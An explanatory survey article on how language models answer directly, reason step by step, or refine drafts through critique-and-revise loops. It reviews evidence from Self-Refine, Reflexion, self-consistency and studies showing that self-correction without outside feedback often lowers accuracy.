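# Critique-and-revise loops and single-pass chain-of-thought reasoning in language models

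## How direct answers, chains of thought and critique loops work

A large language model is a program that continues text. People put questions to it in three main ways. They can ask for the answer alone, or have the model write out its reasoning before answering. They can also use a critique loop, in which the model drafts an answer, receives a written critique and revises the draft, perhaps several times. Companies have begun to build critique loops into products. In March 2026, Microsoft scheduled a preview of a feature called Critique for the Researcher agent in its Copilot assistant. OpenAI's GPT drafts a report, and Anthropic's Claude reviews it for accuracy, completeness and citations (Microsoft, 2026).

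Researchers disagree about whether a critique-and-revise loop achieves anything that one chain of thought, or several independent ones, would not achieve at the same cost. The disagreement depends on details of procedure. Direct answers, chains of thought and critique loops all use the same basic mechanism.

### Generation one token at a time

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given any text, a model computes a probability for every token that could come next. A program then picks one token according to those probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. Patel, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Delay*, a paper on serving models to many users, write the step as

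xₛ₊₁ ~ p( · | x₁, …, xₛ)

where "~" means "drawn from" and the bar means "given". Each token depends on everything before it. Generation ends when the model produces an end marker or the text reaches its maximum length.

The network processes the whole prompt in parallel in one run, which produces the first token of the reply. Each further token takes another run, so a 500-token reply takes 500 runs. When researchers contrast a "single pass" with a loop, they mean one continuous piece of text that no later step rewrites, rather than one run of the network.

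Patel and colleagues explain that what the network stores about each position depends only on the tokens up to that position, so it never changes once computed. A later sentence can contradict an earlier one but cannot alter it. Most language models generate text left to right in this way, though there are other designs, such as diffusion models.

### Answering at once and reasoning first

A direct answer is a draw from π(a | x) with no written reasoning before it, where x is the question, a is the answer, and π is the model, regarded as a probability distribution over texts. This is also called one-shot generation, but "one-shot" more often describes a prompt that contains one worked example, just as "few-shot" describes a prompt with several and "zero-shot" a prompt with none. A model can answer directly after a prompt with any number of worked examples.

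In a chain of thought the model writes intermediate reasoning z before a, in the same text:

π(z, a | x) = π(z | x) · π(a | x, z)

In chain-of-thought reasoning, the model samples the reasoning z given the question, then samples the answer a given both the question and z. Any quantity it works out in z is therefore available as text when it generates a.

Wei, Wang and colleagues named the technique in early 2022, in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They put eight worked examples in the prompt, each with its reasoning spelled out before the answer, and the models followed the pattern. The accuracy of PaLM 540B, a Google language model, rose from 17.9% to 56.9% on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math word problems.

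Two of their control experiments bear on the definition. In one, the model wrote a row of dots instead of the reasoning, which gave it extra runs of the network but no content. In the other, it wrote the reasoning after the answer. LaMDA 137B, a smaller Google model, solved 6.5% of the problems with ordinary prompting, 14.3% with chain-of-thought prompting, 6.4% with the dots and 6.1% with the reasoning after the answer. So for these models, at least, the gain came from the content of z and its place before a, not from extra computation alone.

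A few months later Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, found that the examples were unnecessary. They added the words "Let's think step by step" and got much of the same effect. Their method calls the model once to write z and again, with z pasted back into the prompt, to state a. This is still a single pass, because the second call only extends the text from the first. Rewriting, not the number of calls, distinguishes a loop from a chain of thought. By this definition, today's reasoning models also work in a single pass, although developers have trained them, usually by reinforcement learning, to write very long chains that may check and correct themselves on the way.

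### One problem, three procedures

In an invented problem, a shop cuts a price by 20%, then raises the new price by 20%, and the price ends at 96. What was the original price?

A model that answers directly has to produce the number without writing out any intermediate steps. An easy mistake is to answer 96, because a cut and a rise of the same percentage seem to cancel out.

With a chain of thought, the model might call the first price P, write that it is 0.8P after the cut and 1.2 × 0.8P = 0.96P after the rise, and solve 0.96P = 96 to get P = 100. But it might instead write that a 20% cut and a 20% rise cancel out, leaving the price unchanged. Every later token is then conditional on that sentence, which makes 96 the likely answer. Wei and colleagues read 50 chains in which LaMDA had reached a wrong answer and judged 46% of them almost correct, with a minor mistake such as an arithmetic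 slip or one missing step.

The faulty chain can serve as the draft in a critique loop. The critic receives the problem and the draft, with instructions to look for errors. It checks the proposed answer by cutting 96 by 20%, which gives 76.80, and then raising that by 20%, which gives 92.16. The final price should be 96, so the draft is wrong. The critique can explain that the rise applies to a smaller price than the cut did. The reviser then receives the problem, the draft and the critique, works out that the two changes together multiply the price by 0.96, and divides 96 by 0.96 to get 100. Another critique could check that 100 falls to 80 and then rises to 96, and approve the answer.

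The critic in this example established that 96 was wrong before the loop had produced the correct answer, 100. A critique can identify an error without correcting it. The example is also a favorable case for the loop, because the critic caught the error. If the critic had accepted the cancelling argument, it would have approved the draft, and the loop would have returned 96 after using twice as many calls.

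### What the loop changes

In notation, a critique loop runs as follows:

y₀ ~ π( · | x)

cₜ ~ π( · | x, yₜ)

yₜ₊₁ ~ π( · | x, yₜ, cₜ)

The generator writes the draft y₀, the critic writes the critique cₜ, and the reviser writes the next version yₜ₊₁. A round is one critique followed by one revision. The draft normally contains reasoning as well as an answer, so a loop is usually added to a chain of thought. One model can fill all three roles, so that π stays the same and only the prompts differ, as in the early system described in *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023). *Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) instead gives the critic its own weights and trains them both to judge whether a draft is right and to offer feedback that helps fix it.

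The most obvious difference from a chain of thought is that the critic starts from a finished draft. A check written partway through a chain can use only the text so far, while every token of a critique can draw on the complete draft, including the final answer. This allowed the critic above to take 96 and work the problem forwards.

The critic also has its own instructions, which determine what counts as a fault. Anthropic's *Evaluator optimizer* (2024), a code example of a critique loop, tells the critic to evaluate the draft without attempting the task itself. In its demonstration, the task is to write a small data structure in Python. The critic judged the algorithm correct and efficient but still sent the draft back for better error handling, type hints and documentation. A critic instructed to check only correctness might have accepted the draft.

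The critic's context and weights can also differ from the generator's, and a designer can vary the two separately. In Anthropic's example, the generator writes its thoughts and its response as separate items, and the code passes only the response to the critic. The critic therefore has a fresh context, in which it sees the problem and the draft but not the reasoning behind the draft. Xi and colleagues take the opposite approach, using a critic that has separate weights but sees all of the generator's reasoning.

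A critique-and-revise loop can also replace faulty text. The reviser writes a new version and the loop returns only the last one, so the false sentence about cancelling need not appear in the final answer. In a single pass, that sentence would stay in place and any correction would have to come after it. However, the reviser has the faulty draft in its prompt, so the error still influences what it writes. The reviser can also replace a right answer with a wrong one.

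A loop also needs a stopping rule. A single pass ends when the model produces an end marker, but the three formulas above include no condition for ending a loop. Designers fix the number of rounds, stop when the critic approves the draft, or combine the two. Madaan and colleagues combined them, with a limit of four rounds. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, argue that a loop without a quality threshold or a budget may over-edit the draft or alternate between versions. According to them, deployed systems usually run one or two critiques. A drawback of letting the critic decide is that the loop may end without any revision. In the experiments in *ATLAS* (2026), a paper on how to allocate computation among attempts, the critic accepted the first draft on most questions.

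### What a loop costs, and the plain alternative

A loop with R rounds makes

1 + 2R

calls to the model: one for the draft, then a critique and a revision in each round. Three rounds make seven calls, as *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) counts them. If the loop ends only when the critic approves, the approving critique adds one more call, and a draft that passes immediately costs two.

The number of calls is only a rough measure of computation, because calls differ in length. *Double-Checker* (2025) reports how many tokens a small reasoning model, trained to criticise its own work, generated on problems from a 2024 mathematics competition. The first answer took 13,500 tokens on average, and the three rounds of refinement took 4,600, 3,600 and 3,100. The total was 24,900 tokens, less than double the first answer. With a short draft and long critiques, refinement could easily use more tokens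 than the draft. Each new call must also process the problem and the earlier texts again, although it processes their tokens in parallel.

Anyone willing to pay for seven calls could spend them differently. Self-consistency, which Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced, samples N independent chains of thought for the same question and returns the most common final answer:

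â = the a that maximises Σᵢ 1(aᵢ = a), for i = 1, …, N

The term 1(aᵢ = a) equals one when chain i ends in answer a and zero otherwise, so the sum counts the votes for a. The vote ignores how each chain reached its answer. In effect, it estimates which answer has the greatest total probability across all the chains that lead to it. With 40 chains, PaLM 540B's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 56.5% to 74.4%. The chains do not interact, so a system can run them in parallel, whereas each step of a critique loop has to wait for the previous one.

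The method needs answers that a program can compare, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters. Wang and colleagues note that extending it to open-ended text would require a way to measure whether two texts agree. The method also needs the errors to be spread across different answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, points out that the correct answer can win the vote even if only 30% of the chains reach it, provided that the wrong answers differ from one another. In the price problem, many of the wrong answers may well be the same. If 30% of the chains reach 100 and 40% reach 96 through the cancelling argument, the vote returns 96, and more samples only make that result more certain. Voting does not include substituting 96 back into the problem to check it. A critic might do this, if it does not accept the same argument.

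### Where a critique can come from

*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) surveys the sources of critique and finds a weakness in each. A model that criticises its own answer may miss errors for the same reason it made them, and it cannot supply knowledge it lacks. Tools such as test suites and search engines provide outside results, but the model may misread the cause of a failure, and many tasks have no such test. Critiques from other models help only if those models are really different from the generator. Lessons stored from earlier attempts can carry old mistakes into new work.

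Intrinsic self-correction is revision by the same model with no outside information about whether its answer was right. External feedback is information from outside the model, such as a test result, a search result or a proof checker's output. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) explains that experimenters keep the two apart because an improvement that relies on external feedback does not show that a model can recognise its own mistakes. In the price problem, a calculator's answer of 92.16 would be external feedback, while the same multiplication done by the model in its own critique would be intrinsic self-correction.

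| Procedure | Text generated | Model calls | Source of the critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | a | 1 | None |
| Chain of thought | z, then a | Usually 1 | None |
| Self-consistency | N separate chains, then a vote | N | None |
| Loop with self-critique | y₀, then critiques and revisions in turn | 1 + 2R | The same model under another prompt |
| Loop with a separate critic | The same | 1 + 2R | A different model, or one trained as a critic |
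| Loop with a tool | y₀, then a revision after each tool result | 1 + R, plus R tool runs | A test suite, calculator, search engine or proof checker |
| Loop with memory | New drafts that draw on stored notes | Varies | Lessons from earlier attempts |

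## The view that critique and revision add something a single pass lacks

The case for critique loops starts from the fact that a model generating text left to right cannot change a token once it has generated it. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) describes this as the main structural weakness of such models, because an early error may spread through all the reasoning that follows. *Corrector Sampling in Language Models* (2025) addresses the same limit with a sampling method that goes back over a window of earlier tokens and replaces some of them, whereas a critique loop replaces the whole draft.

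Advocates also argue that a critic can apply standards that the generator neglected. Madaan and colleagues, who developed Self-Refine, give the example of a person who drafts the email "Send me the data ASAP", notices on reflection that it may seem rude, and writes a politer request. The writer presumably already knew how to be polite but was not thinking about politeness while drafting.

A critique can also show the reviser what to change. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, gives the example of a solution that leaves something out. The critique identifies the omission, and the reviser fixes it without regenerating the rest. An attempt from scratch might include the missing piece but get something else wrong.

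### Mistakes that a model makes but can recognise

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) provide some of the most direct evidence on early commitment in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*. They put 1,500 yes/no questions to ChatGPT and GPT-4, such as whether a number is prime or whether a series of flights connects two cities. Working out the answers takes more steps than the network can perform in the single run that produces one token. But GPT-4 began its reply with "yes" or "no" about 96% of the time and ChatGPT about 98% of the time, and they justified the answer afterwards. GPT-4 was right on only 16.6% of the questions and ChatGPT on 39.9%.

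GPT-4 answered "no" when asked whether 9677 is prime, then justified this by factoring it as 13 × 745, which equals 9685. When the researchers asked in a new session whether 13 is a factor of 9677, GPT-4 correctly answered "no". Across the three sets of questions, GPT-4 identified 87% of its own false claims in a new session, and ChatGPT identified 67%. The weights were the same both times, so the earlier "no" in the context seems to have led the model to make a claim it would otherwise have rejected.

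This is good evidence that a fresh context can help, but it doesn't show that a critique loop would have caught the errors. The researchers extracted each false claim and asked about it directly, whereas a critic has to find the false claim in a whole draft. Prompting the models to reason before answering, with "Let's think step by step", also cut errors to zero on one set of questions, to at most 10% on another and to at most 30% on the third. This supports using a chain of thought instead of answering directly, but doesn't show that a loop improves on a chain of thought. The remaining failures are more relevant to the loop, because about 95% of GPT-4's failures under this prompt included a claim that it could recognise as false.

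Models can also perform well despite committing to choices early. *Diffusion Language Models* (2026) notes that left-to-right models have difficulty revisiting earlier choices but have still achieved state-of-the-art results. Zhang and colleagues also saw GPT-4 occasionally point out its own mistake and change its answer within the same reply.

### How Self-Refine works

Each of Self-Refine's three prompts contains worked examples. Those in the first pair a task with an output, those in the second add feedback on the output, and those in the third add an improved output as well. Self-Refine involves no training, so the model must infer the role of critic or reviser from the examples.

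Madaan and colleagues wrote the feedback examples to be "actionable", meaning they propose a concrete change, and "specific", meaning they point to particular phrases or lines. In one demonstration, the draft is a program that adds the numbers from 1 to N in a loop. The critique attributes the program's slowness to the loop and suggests the formula N(N + 1)/2. The reviser then replaces the loop with a single line.

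In the simplest critique loop, the reviser sees only the latest draft and critique. Self-Refine gives it the full history:

yₜ₊₁ ~ π( · | x, y₀, c₀, …, yₜ, cₜ)

The purpose is to let the model avoid repeating earlier mistakes. The price is a prompt that grows with every round.

The stopping rule differed between tasks. When reversing a review's sentiment, the loop ran until the text reached the target sentiment or four rounds had passed. For dialogue, the critic scored each reply on ten qualities, including relevance, informativeness and safety. The loop ran for at most three rounds and returned the highest-scoring revision, which was not necessarily the last.

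Choosing the best version matters because revisions can make the output worse. In one run, the model had to invent an acronym for a long title, and the critic scored the successive versions 11, 17, 12 and 17 out of 25. The dialogue procedure excluded the first draft from the choice, so it could not select that draft even if it was the best.

### Results by task

Madaan and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on seven tasks and reported an average improvement of about 20 percentage points. These are the results for GPT-4:

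| Task | What the score counts | First draft | After the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue response | Comparisons won | 25.4% | 74.6% |
| Sentiment reversal | Comparisons won | 3.8% | 36.2% |
| Acronym generation | Comparisons won | 30.4% | 56.0% |
| Constrained generation | Comparisons won | 4.4% | 61.3% |
| Code readability | Variables with suitable names | 27.4% | 56.2% |
| Code optimisation | Programs made faster | 27.3% | 36.0% |
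| Grade-school math | Problems solved | 92.9% | 93.1% |

In constrained generation, the model must write a sentence that includes 20 to 30 given words. The figures above come from the final version of the paper, in which Madaan and colleagues counted a sentence as a winner only if it covered more of the words and made sense. In their preprint, they measured only coverage and reported a rise from 15% to 45%. The task suits a critique loop because a first draft can easily miss some of the words, and a critic can list them.

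Most of the improvement came early. Averaged over the three models, the code optimisation score rose from 22.0 to 27.0 in the first round, then to 27.9 and 28.8 in the next two.

To test whether the content of the critique mattered, the researchers replaced it with generic advice, such as an instruction to make the code more efficient, or removed it altogether. On code optimisation, ChatGPT scored 27.5 with specific feedback, 26.0 with generic feedback and 24.8 with none. GPT-3.5 scored 56.4, 54.0 and 48.0 on acronyms under the same conditions. Specific feedback was only slightly better than generic feedback on both tasks. The difference was much larger on sentiment reversal, where ChatGPT scored 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback and 0 with none. Without feedback, the model repeated its text or made unrelated changes.

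The critic was also the main source of failure. Madaan and colleagues read 35 cases from code optimisation and math in which the loop had not improved the draft. In 33% of them the critique located the error in the wrong place, in 61% it suggested an unsuitable fix, and in the remaining 6% the reviser mishandled good advice.

### What the preference scores measure

A math problem has one right answer, so a program can mark each draft separately. The scores for dialogue, sentiment and acronyms come from comparisons instead. A judge, usually a language model, compares the first draft with the revised version and picks the better one or declares a tie. The draft's score is the share of comparisons in which the judge picks it.

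This explains how GPT-4's first drafts could score only 3.8% on sentiment reversal. They beat their revisions in 3.8% of the comparisons, lost in 36.2%, and tied in the other 60%. The score doesn't measure how often the drafts succeeded at the task. When Madaan and colleagues ran a standard sentiment classifier on GPT-3.5's first drafts, it found the intended sentiment in 100% of those meant to be positive and 92% of those meant to be negative. The loop raised the second figure to 93.6%.

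The drafts had therefore already reversed the sentiment, at least for GPT-3.5, and the revisions won mainly by being more emphatic. In one example, GPT-4 turned praise for a restaurant's food into a review that called it "atrocious". The critique described this as already very negative but still called for a more negative version. Two rounds later, the food was "absolutely revolting". The judge's instructions favored exciting language as well as the right sentiment, which gave the revision an advantage, but whether it was a better review depends on what the user wanted.

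The dialogue result has more support. The scores of 25.4% and 74.6% add up to 100%, so they do not include ties, but human judges had the option of calling a tie. They preferred GPT-4's revised reply in 54% of cases and its first draft in 16%, and rated the two equal in the other 30%. The judges did not know which reply was which, but they were the researchers themselves.

The prompt for the first draft weakens this comparison. It listed the desired qualities, so the critic's criteria were not entirely new. But the published prompt describes an interesting reply as one that "is not interesting", and its first example reply, "That's just the way it is", is scored 17 out of 30 in the feedback prompt. A better first prompt might have closed some of the gap without critique.

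Code optimisation is a more reliable test because a program's speed does not depend on a judge's taste. GPT-4's 8.7-point gain was statistically significant, but ChatGPT's 3.6-point gain was not.

On math, the loop barely helped any of the models. Madaan and colleagues attribute this to the critic's failure to tell whether a solution contained an error. ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases, although it had solved only about 75% of the problems. When the researchers used the correct answers to select only wrong solutions for revision, GPT-3.5 rose from 64.1% to 68.9% and GPT-4 from 92.9% to 93.8%. According to an appendix, the math loop also used the correct answer to decide when to move on, so even the small gains in the main results may have relied on outside information.

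Madaan and colleagues also compared the revised output with four separate first drafts from ChatGPT, and human judges still preferred the revision. This does not settle whether the loop is worth the extra compute, which would require comparing methods that use the same amount. The method also required a capable model. Vicuna-13B, a smaller open model, could write first drafts but often failed to produce usable feedback or follow it.

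### Reflexion and lessons from failed attempts

Self-Refine edits a draft, whereas *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) has the model start the task again with notes on what went wrong. An "actor" attempts the task and an "evaluator" scores the attempt. If the attempt fails, a language model reads the record of it and writes a short reflection, which the program stores and adds to the prompt for the next attempt. The memory usually holds one to three reflections.

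In one example, the task is to examine a mug with a desk lamp in a simulated room. The model picks up the mug, looks for a lamp and fails. Its reflection notes that the lamp was on desk 1 and that it should have found the lamp first. On the second attempt, it goes to desk 1, takes the mug and turns on the lamp. The model might have lost this information if it had recorded only success or failure.

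The main results depended on different feedback signals. On 134 household tasks from a collection called ALFWorld, the environment reported when a task was complete. A hand-written rule also triggered a reflection if the model kept repeating an action or took more than 30 steps. The system completed 130 of the tasks over 12 trials. A version that restarted without reflections stopped improving after six or seven trials.

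For HotPotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, a program compared each answer with the correct one and allowed another attempt if it was wrong. GPT-4, using a chain of thought and given the relevant passages, rose from 68% to 80% on 100 questions. Accuracy could not fall, because the model retried only the questions it had answered wrongly. Still, writing a reflection before retrying seems to have helped. Simply retrying the failed questions solved none of them, and adding a reflection gave 8 points more than showing the model its previous attempt.

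The best-known result is on HumanEval, a collection of Python programming problems, where GPT-4's accuracy rose from 80.1% to 91.0%. The model wrote up to six tests for its own program, and the computer ran them. The feedback was partly external, because it came from running the code, but the model supplied the expected results. On MBPP, another set of Python problems, the same method lowered accuracy from 80.1% to 77.1%. Shinn and colleagues traced this to weak tests. Programs that passed all the model's tests were still wrong 16.3% of the time on MBPP, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval.

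An experiment in *Reflexion* itself suggests that the 91% did not come from verbal self-reflection alone, contrary to Tayal and colleagues. On 50 hard problems in the programming language Rust, GPT-4 solved 60% at the first attempt. It solved 68% with both tests and reflections, 60% with tests alone, and 52% with reflections alone. Without tests, it could not tell when a program was already correct, and it made harmful edits. The written critique therefore helped only when GPT-4 also had test results showing which programs had failed.

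Reflexion also failed to help on WebShop, a simulated online store. Shinn and colleagues stopped after four trials because the model had not improved and its reflections were not useful. They concluded that the method does not work for tasks that need a lot of varied exploration.

### Critique and revision in training

A few months before Self-Refine, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) used critique and revision to produce training data in *Constitutional AI*. They gave a model prompts designed to provoke harmful replies, then had it criticise each reply according to a written principle and rewrite it. They repeated this four times per prompt, drawing at random from 16 principles, and fine-tuned a model on the revisions. A second stage used reinforcement learning. The trained model needs no loop when it answers a user, because training has already built the effect of the revisions into its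 weights.

Bai and colleagues also tested whether the critiques were necessary by having models revise their replies without critiquing them first. Critiques made the revisions of small models less harmful but made no noticeable difference for large ones. The largest model's critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, yet its revisions were generally less harmful than the original replies. Large models could apparently revise their replies mostly from the instruction to remove harmful content.

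### What later work kept and what it dropped

Researchers in 2025 and 2026 still held that feedback should be specific, but relied less on the model to produce it unaided. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on 1,000 problems from 11 fields, including law, mathematics and the humanities, and graded each answer against a checklist. When the models had to find their own faults over five turns, Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 1.8 points and DeepSeek-R1 lost 0.1. When they were given the checklist items they had missed, most of the larger models scored above 90%, and Claude Opus 4.1 reached 98.4%.

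The feedback in the second condition made revision easier by listing exactly what the grader would check. Still, the result shows that these models could revise well once they knew what was missing, which fits the earlier finding that most Self-Refine failures began with the critic. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026) finds, however, that even complete and exact feedback does not guarantee a good revision, and that models differ in how they use it.

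Other researchers have changed how systems produce and judge critiques. *LongSumEval* (2026) uses questions and answers to check summaries of long documents, then turns the results into instructions for revision. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) evaluates a critique by whether a particular writer model uses it to improve the intended aspect of the text, so a plausible critique that doesn't change the draft would rate poorly.

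Explicit self-critique also has some recent support on math. *Refining Over Resampling* (2026) found that adding a critique stage improved refinement in most settings. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model, accuracy rose from 65.0% to 67.5% on one benchmark and from 44.9% to 47.2% on another. The paper concludes that critique is especially useful for weaker models, much as Bai and colleagues found for harmlessness.

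Rahmani, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Output Critique*, kept the loop but replaced the critique. In their method, Self-Thought, the model reads the problem and its draft and writes a structured description of the task, including the variables, the constraints and the general type of problem. It then uses this description to write a new solution. They compared one round of the method with one round of Self-Refine and of a version of Reflexion in which the model evaluates its own output. The table gives average accuracy over five tasks, which include competition mathematics, word sorting and chess puzzles:

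| Model | First draft | Self-Refine | Reflexion | Self-Thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 30% | 25% | 23% | 54% |
| GPT-4o | 34% | 36% | 34% | 51% |
| o3-mini | 73% | 70% | 72% | 78% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 69% | 61% | 55% | 72% |

The older methods often made answers worse. On the Game of 24, where the model must combine four numbers to make 24, Self-Refine turned nearly two thirds of GPT-4o-mini's right answers into wrong ones. Self-Thought raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on the game from 39% to 88%. Self-Thought's advantage was much smaller for the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1.

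Rahmani and colleagues attribute the improvement to analyzing the problem rather than criticizing the answer. If they are right, their result supports making a second attempt but not necessarily using a critic. A model might improve as much by writing the same analysis before its first draft, as part of an ordinary chain of thought.

Later work is also less optimistic about repeated rounds than early work was. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) measured how much information each revision added when a model revised its own answers up to five times. The gains levelled off after the first pass, and the paper recommends using the remaining computation for independent samples or external verification.

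## The view that a model cannot correct itself without new information

Sceptics of critique loops ask why a model that can correct its answer doesn't give the correct answer at the first attempt, a question Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) raised in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. A critic with the same weights as the generator has the same knowledge, and neither the problem nor the draft it reads indicates whether the draft is right. Huang and colleagues suggest that a good first prompt should already produce the model's best answer, so asking for a critique just adds another prompt, which may lead the model away from that answer.

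Taken literally, this argument would also rule out gains from chain-of-thought reasoning, which can greatly improve accuracy without adding outside evidence. Writing more text can evidently help a model use information it already has. Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability*, argue that a critique can help in the same way, by giving the model more reasoning to draw on when it produces its final answer. The sceptics' case therefore depends on experiments, especially those testing whether models can distinguish their right answers from their wrong ones.

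### Accuracy before and after self-correction

Huang and colleagues tested models on GSM8K, HotpotQA without its Wikipedia passages, and CommonSenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. Each model answered a question, then went through up to two rounds of reviewing its answer and answering again in light of the review. GPT-3.5 answered all 1,319 GSM8K questions and 1,221 CommonSenseQA questions. The other models answered random samples of 200 from each, and the HotpotQA set had 100 questions. The last column of the table shows the results when the researchers used the answer key to end the loop as soon as an answer was right.

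| Model | Questions | First answer | One round | Two rounds | With the answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | HotpotQA | 26.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 29.0% |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4 | CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% | 85.5% |
| GPT-4 | HotpotQA | 49.0% | 49.0% | 43.0% | 59.0% |
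| GPT-4-Turbo | GSM8K | 91.5% | 88.0% | 90.0% | Not tested |
| GPT-4-Turbo | CommonSenseQA | 84.0% | 81.5% | 83.0% | Not tested |
| Llama-2 70B | GSM8K | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% | Not tested |
| Llama-2 70B | CommonSenseQA | 64.0% | 37.5% | 36.5% | Not tested |

Without the key, every model's final score was lower than its first on every set. Some of the losses are too small to mean much, such as GPT-4-Turbo's two or three questions out of 200. But Llama-2 lost more than 25 points on both sets, and GPT-3.5 lost 34 on CommonSenseQA. Huang and colleagues point out that the wrong options in CommonSenseQA often seem relevant to the question, so a model reviewing its answer can easily switch to one of them.

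On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer 74.7% of the time. It more often changed a right answer to a wrong one than the reverse. In one example, it correctly calculated that two yogurts a day for 30 days, at four for $5, cost $75. When asked to find problems with this answer, it reported a mistake in the calculation.

False alarms also explain much of the damage in *MatSciBench* (2025), a more recent test on materials science questions. Five models that were not using a reasoning mode made 342 answers worse and 233 better by revising them. In 69.6% of the cases where a right answer became wrong, the model had criticised a correct solution. The harm was greatest on easy questions, where there were more right answers to begin with. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) similarly reports that, on HotpotQA questions of medium difficulty, reflection helped when most of the model's candidate answers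 were wrong but was often harmful when at least half were right.

### How an answer key inflates the results

Earlier papers had reported large gains on the same question sets. Huang and colleagues traced these gains to the stopping rule. The experimenters had checked each answer against the answer key and stopped the revisions once it was correct, so the model revised only wrong answers. Reflexion used this stopping rule on HotpotQA.

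Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and that revising makes one in ten of its right answers wrong and corrects one in four of its wrong ones. If it revises every answer, it loses 8 right answers and gains 5, so its score falls to 77. If the experimenter uses the answer key to exempt right answers from revision, the model still gains 5 but loses none, and its score rises to 85. The model is no better at revising in the second case. The extra eight points come from the answer key, which someone who needed the model's answers wouldn't have.

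On multiple-choice questions, the answer key can raise a model's score even if the model has no skill at correcting itself. CommonSenseQA has five options per question, and GPT-3.5 first got 24.2% of the questions wrong. If random guesses among the untried options replaced its revisions, they would fix a quarter of the errors in the first round and a third of the remainder in the second, bringing the score to 87.9%. GPT-3.5 reached 89.7% with its own revisions. The same calculation gives 91% for GPT-4, which reached only 85.5%.

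Guessing can't account for the gains on GSM8K, where the answer can be any number. The models found some right answers there on a further attempt, but they had no way to identify which questions needed one.

Huang and colleagues also found that a weak first prompt can make a loop look useful. In Self-Refine's constrained generation task, the original first prompt did not clearly tell the model to include all the given words, but the critic looked for missing ones. With those prompts, the loop raised GPT-3.5's coverage of the words from 53.0% to 61.1%. When the researchers added the instruction to the first prompt, the first draft scored 81.8%, and the loop lowered this to 75.1%.

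Some gains attributed to criticism may also come from having more attempts. Huang and colleagues had three copies of GPT-3.5 read each other's answers to GSM8K questions and revise their own over two rounds. This took nine responses per question and reached 83.0% accuracy, while a simple vote over nine independent responses reached 88.2%.

### Puzzles that a program can check

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, chose puzzles for which a short program can check any proposed solution. Unlike an answer key, such a program does not require a solution in advance, so people could use one in practice.

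GPT-4 attempted 100 instances each of the Game of 24, graph coloring, Blocksworld and Mystery Blocksworld. In graph coloring, it had to color the points of a network so that no two linked points shared a color. In Blocksworld, it had to list the moves that would put a set of blocks into a required arrangement. Mystery Blocksworld has the same structure but uses misleading or meaningless names for the actions and properties.

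In the self-critique condition, GPT-4 also judged its own solutions. If it rejected one, it tried again with a prompt containing the critique and the full history of attempts, for up to 15 rounds. In the other conditions, a program judged the solutions. The table shows the share of puzzles solved and how often GPT-4 rejected correct solutions in a separate test of its judgment.

| Puzzle | First answer | Self-critique | Checker says only "wrong" | Checker names first error | Checker, 15 fresh attempts | GPT-4's false alarms |
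|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 38% | 28% | 20.7% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 37% | 40% | 95.8% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 87% | 68% | 15.5% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 8% | 9% | 97.1% |

Self-critique reduced the score on three of the puzzles and raised it on Blocksworld, where GPT-4 was least likely to reject a correct solution. In graph colouring, GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 correct solutions, so the loop discarded good answers and often had a worse one when the rounds ran out. Stechly and colleagues also gave GPT-4 a set of 100 correct colourings they had prepared. In 72 of its critiques, it described a nonexistent link between two points.

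Overall accuracy can hide this problem. GPT-4 judged 79.6% of the Mystery Blocksworld plans correctly, but 397 of the 500 plans were wrong, so a critic that rejected every plan would have scored 79.4%.

Self-critique did better in an experiment reported in an appendix, where the critic had to reason step by step before giving its verdict. Its false alarms on the Game of 24 fell from 20.7% to 4.3%, and the loop solved 32% of the puzzles instead of 3%, close to the 38% that GPT-4 solved with an exact checker. But the critic wrote 17 times as many tokens, and the change did not help on graph colouring or Blocksworld. Some of the gain may also reflect the advantage of a chain of thought over a direct answer, because the prompt for the initial solutions told GPT-4 to write the answer first.

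### How much the content of the feedback mattered

On three of the four puzzles, naming the first error instead of saying only that the answer was wrong changed the scores by two points or less, and listing every error was no better. This counts against the idea that criticism works by showing the reviser what to fix, because detailed feedback should then help more than a bare verdict. In one Game of 24 problem, with the numbers 1, 1, 4 and 6, GPT-4 needed seven rounds of accurate feedback to reach a solution, although multiplying the four numbers gives 24.

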